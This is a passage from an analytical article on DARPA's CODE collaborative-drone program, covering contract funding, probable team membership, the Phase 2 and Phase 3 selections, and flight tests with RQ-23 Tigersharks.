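The $11.7 million cited in some press reports is therefore the government's funding for Lockheed Martin over both phases. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Keeps CODEing* mistakenly calls it the total investment in the program so far. The total must be higher, because the $11.7 million leaves out Raytheon, Leidos and all the developers with their own contracts, and DARPA put CODE's funding for fiscal 2015 alone at $19 million.

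The government contributed 70% more to Phase 2 than to Phase 1, which fits the change in the work. Lockheed Martin had finished its preliminary design and now had to develop its set of algorithms further and prepare for flights. DARPA obligated $3,250,000 at signing, 44% of its Phase 2 funding. The work was due to finish in May 2017, close to the date in DARPA's 2014 plan, although Phase 2 had started a few months late.

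### Raytheon's undisclosed amount

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, Raytheon tackle DARPA project to enable cooperating UAVs* (2016) noted that July that DARPA had not specified how much Raytheon would receive. A search for the amount, including by contract number, found nothing.

DARPA's 2014 plan had $15 million for Phase 2 contractors, and Lockheed Martin's funding would have left $7.6 million of that for Raytheon and any developers DARPA paid directly. This is a rough estimate, and the actual amount could have been higher because the program's budget had grown since 2014.

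The search found no Pentagon notice for Raytheon, which suggests that its contract was probably worth slightly less than Lockheed Martin's. The list that includes Lockheed Martin's modification covers contracts worth $6.5 million or more, so a smaller Raytheon contract would not have qualified. The evidence is thin, though, because the Pentagon could have announced Raytheon's contract on another day, in a notice that the search missed.

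### Who joined which team

DARPA wrote only that the six developers would "collaborate in various ways" with the two integrators, and did not assign any of them to a team. The best clue to Lockheed Martin's team is the Pentagon notice, which lists where the team would work and the percentage of work in each place. Orlando had 55%, Cherry Hill in New Jersey 20% and Fort Worth in Texas 14%, and Lockheed Martin has its own operations in all three. The remaining 11% was spread over five cities, three of which match the locations of developers on DARPA's list.

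| Developer | Location in DARPA's list | Matching work site | Probable team (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Information Flow Technologies | Minneapolis, Minnesota | Minneapolis, 4% | Lockheed Martin |
| Soar Technology | Ann Arbor, Michigan | Ann Arbor, 3% | Lockheed Martin |
| Daniel H. Wagner Associates | Hampton, Virginia | Exton, Pennsylvania, 2% | Lockheed Martin, less certain |
| Scientific Systems Company | Woburn, Massachusetts | None | Raytheon |
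| SRI International | Menlo Park, California | None | Raytheon, less certain |
| Vencore Labs | Basking Ridge, New Jersey | None | Raytheon, less certain |

Minneapolis and Ann Arbor are good matches because both cities appear in DARPA's list. Wagner is a weaker match because DARPA placed the company in Hampton, and the match depends on its other office, in Exton.

The amounts are also plausible. If the percentages apply to the full $11.1 million, Minneapolis would get about $440,000, Ann Arbor $330,000 and Exton $220,000. If they apply only to the government's money, they would get about $300,000, $220,000 and $150,000. The three developers' fiscal 2015 obligations ranged from $263,392 to $534,887, so these would be similar contracts, somewhat smaller than before.

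The other three developers, Scientific Systems, SRI and Vencore Labs, probably joined Raytheon, since DARPA expected all six to work with the integrators and none of the three matches a Lockheed Martin site. Scientific Systems also worked for Raytheon under a separate subcontract, which is some independent support for its placement. SRI and Vencore Labs are placed only by elimination. Their staff could have worked at one of Lockheed Martin's own sites, or a developer could have served both teams. No company on DARPA's list matches the last two cities, Pittsburgh and Philadelphia, which had 1% each.

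If the matches are right, the developers had a small part in Lockheed Martin's Phase 2. The three matching cities account for 9% of the work, and all five smaller sites together account for only 11%. In Phase 1, the seven developers received a quarter of the money that went to the ten winners in fiscal 2015.

### DARPA's reasons

DARPA's announcement explains fairly well what the agency thought Phase 1 had achieved and why it wanted to continue the program, but not why it preferred these two teams.

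Phase 1 produced a demonstration in simulation and progress on the interface and the open architectures. The case for continuing rested mostly on what the software might do later. Ledé said the selected behaviors would let existing aircraft carry out complex missions where an enemy had disrupted communications, navigation and "other critical elements of the targeting chain". DARPA also expected the software to help existing aircraft survive and to make future ones quicker and cheaper to develop. It said these benefits depended on a successful demonstration, which simulation alone could not provide.

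Flight tests were thus the obvious next step, and DARPA had already planned them in its February 2016 budget request, four months before it announced the two teams. DARPA later increased CODE's funding to $28.8 million for fiscal 2017, about 50% more than in 2015, according to its February 2018 request. The increase shows that DARPA was seriously committed to the program, but it isn't evidence of which companies deserved the work.

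The June announcement does not compare Lockheed Martin or Raytheon with Leidos or any other bidder. Ledé's praise of Phase 1 seems to cover Leidos as well as the two winners, because he credited the transition plans to work with "our performers", a term that DARPA uses for all its contractors. His one remark about the two winning teams concerned the 20 or so behaviors, and he did not say that another team's behaviors were worse. The criteria DARPA used to judge proposals are unknown.

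The contract records are evidence against two simple explanations of the selection: that DARPA kept the companies in which it had invested most, and that it favored companies willing to share the cost. DARPA's table of fiscal 2015 contracts shows about $855,000 more for Leidos than for Raytheon, yet Raytheon continued. Willingness to share the cost might have helped Lockheed Martin, but Raytheon's Phase 1 contract was an ordinary one with the Air Force Research Laboratory, and there is no sign that Raytheon contributed its own money. The scores for the Phase 2 proposals would be much better evidence, but agencies seldom publish them.

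### The companies that did not continue

Leidos and Barnstorm Research are the two Phase 1 winners missing from Phase 2. DARPA's announcement names eight companies under the subheading "Eight companies participating in Phase 2 research", so the list is evidently meant to be complete.

DARPA did not mention either company or explain their absence from the list. It is unclear whether they submitted proposals for Phase 2, so DARPA may not have rejected them.

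### From two teams to one

DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018) reports that both teams flew their software at China Lake on RQ-23 Tigersharks, small unmanned aircraft modified so that CODE could control their course, altitude, speed and sensors. The flights mainly tested the open architecture and the equipment for later trials. Ledé said the tests had exceeded their objectives for this infrastructure, but he reported only "promising progress" on collaboration.

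In the same announcement, on 8 January 2018, DARPA selected only Raytheon for Phase 3. It again gave no reason, and Ledé praised both teams' flights.

The tests then moved to Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes a three-week series there in which up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft faced simulated air defenses and went without communications or GPS for extended periods. By then the software included third-party algorithms, which the open architecture was intended partly to allow.

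In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six Tigersharks flew with up to 14 virtual aircraft. During four runs, the team activated virtual targets, threats and countermeasures. DARPA reported success but gave no scores. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended CODE for, and the team scaled the virtual threats to match. The test was good evidence that the software could coordinate several real aircraft, but weaker evidence of how it would perform at combat speeds.

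Naval Air Systems Command, which develops and supports the Navy's aircraft, was to take over CODE when DARPA's role ended later that year. The government owned the software, so the Navy could share it without depending on Raytheon. Stephen Kracinovich, director of autonomy strategy at the command's aircraft division, said if the Army wanted the prototype, the Navy would supply the software and a secure environment for developing it further.
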